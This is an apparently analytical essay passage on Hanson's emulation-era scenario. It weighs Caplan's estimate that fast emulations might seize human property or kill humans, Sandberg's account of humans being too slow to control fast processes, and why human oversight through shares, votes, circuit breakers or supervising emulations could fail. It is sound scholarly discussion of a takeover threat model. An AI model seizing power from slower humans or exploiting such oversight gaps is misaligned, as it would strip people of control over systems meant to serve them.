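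His worst case requires a virtual world on a server that outsiders can't hack or destroy. He supposes that by then the server might be light-years from anyone who cared to interfere. Hanson's emulations would all be on Earth, crowded into a few cities that trade and compete, so a frozen regime would have rivals nearby. But to control what came next, it would only have to keep its servers safe for ten calendar months, during which its citizens would live through eight centuries of unchanging government.

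To outlast the era, the regime would also have to make the de novo AI preserve it. Karnofsky doesn't work through a case like this. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it.

If a regime became permanent, most of the era would be uneventful, but the era would still be important for its effects. In *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky judges our own century by whether it shapes the civilisations that follow for billions of years. By that standard, a few decisive weeks could matter more than all the subjective centuries around them. Candidates include the weeks when people write the first rules for emulations and the weeks when emulations hand their economy over to AI.

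### Caplan's argument about conflict

Caplan thinks fast time would make the era dangerous for biological humans. Hanson hopes that emulations will leave humans and their property alone because both depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has just a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own. Since emulations live through millennia in one human year, he calculates a risk of about 40% a year. The formula is

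P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the risk per generation and n is the number of generations. Getting 40% takes about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, that means a new generation every ten subjective years:

| Length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Risk per calendar year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% |

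If a generation is a century-long career, Caplan's assumption gives a 5% risk. In his rejoinder at Econlib, he says his argument implies humans are likely to be wiped out one year into the era, but even a 40% risk is too low to call "likely". At that rate, the risk over two years would be about 63%.

The formula also assumes that each generation's risk is independent of what happened before. Suppose instead that there is a 95% chance that the institutions are sound and nobody ever attacks humans. In the other 5% of cases, they are unsound and each generation has a 10% chance of attacking. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the total over a hundred generations is only 5%. Centuries of peace would then be evidence that the institutions worked. Caplan answers this in his later summary at Econlib, where he expects the risk to rise as emulations form a separate identity within a few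 of their own generations. They would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy.

Whether the risk builds up over subjective or calendar time depends on what an attack requires. Resentment, ideology and conspiracy develop as fast as emulations think, which fits Caplan's argument. Taking property might require little more, since shares and bank balances are records on computers that emulations run. Killing humans would require moving machines to where the humans live, which Hanson expects to be far from the emulation cities. If the machines took a day to arrive, the attackers' opponents would have 2.7 subjective years to organise against them. The risk from earthquakes and other natural disasters builds up over calendar time, so it would be small in a ten-month era.

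Caplan doesn't say where his 0.5% comes from, and someone who started with 0.5% per calendar year would find the whole era fairly safe. His argument still shows that a risk that seems small to each generation of emulations can be large for one generation of humans. In his reply, Hanson doesn't dispute the calculation. He says he offered only "a reasonable hope" and can say little about what happens to humans after the era.

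His best reason for hope is that retired emulations would be in the same position as humans, since both are slow, live on their savings and can't defend themselves. Most workers expect to retire, so they have a reason to protect the property of slow minds. This protects humans only if the law treats the two groups alike, and emulations could easily write a law that took property only from people with biological bodies. Caplan doesn't expect them to write such a law, because he thinks employers would select emulations for docility.

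### Ten months for everyone else

In his rejoinder, Caplan calls Hanson's claim that very little happens to biological humans during the era bizarre, because on Hanson's own account they become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asks how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion, politics and the pursuit of status. Both have a point. Losing every job and gaining a fortune within months would be among the biggest events in human history, but a child conceived on the first day would be born only weeks before the era ended. Most of the effects on families and beliefs would come later, if humans survived that long.

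Sandberg describes two problems that arise when a process runs much faster than the people affected by it. A "cybernetic gap" is a difference in speed between a process and whatever is supposed to control it. An "ethical gap" is a difference in speed between the process and the human world, which makes it hard for people to decide what goals it should serve. A late correction can be worse than none, as when someone steering a boat reacts too slowly and swings it from side to side. If a parliament took six months to pass a law on emulations, their economy would have grown 64-fold and its inhabitants would have lived through 500 years by the time it passed.

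Caplan thinks humans would remain in charge because they would still own much of the economy. But Hanson, replying to a commenter at Econlib, pointed out that stockholders have little control over public firms even now. An annual shareholders' meeting might take place only once in the entire era. Humans would also have little power in elections if votes were weighted by speed, which Hanson considers more workable than one vote per emulation. Eight billion humans would have less than 0.1% of the vote against ten billion emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

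People could try to write the rules in advance. Stock exchanges already use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading faster than any official could, but Sandberg warns that these catch only the events their designers described and can create a false sense of security. Governments could also impose speed limits, or appoint fast emulations to supervise other emulations. The supervisors would understand events as they happened, but they would experience decades between reports, and humans would have to trust them during that time. Sandberg adds that the slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation, so fast minds have a reason to exclude humans from their conversations.

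He also suggests that people and organisations have a "change budget", the amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity. A transformation that would be harmless if gradual may be destructive if it comes all at once. Emulations would have eight subjective centuries to get used to a thousandfold larger economy, while humans would have ten months. If a person took a week to read an emulation's novel, 19 years would pass for its author.

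Humans would therefore have to take most measures to protect themselves before the era began. Hanson told MIT IDE that the change could happen within five years of starting, so people should prepare beforehand instead of waiting for clear signs. He recommends making sure everybody has assets or insurance to live on when wages disappear, and teaching children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation.
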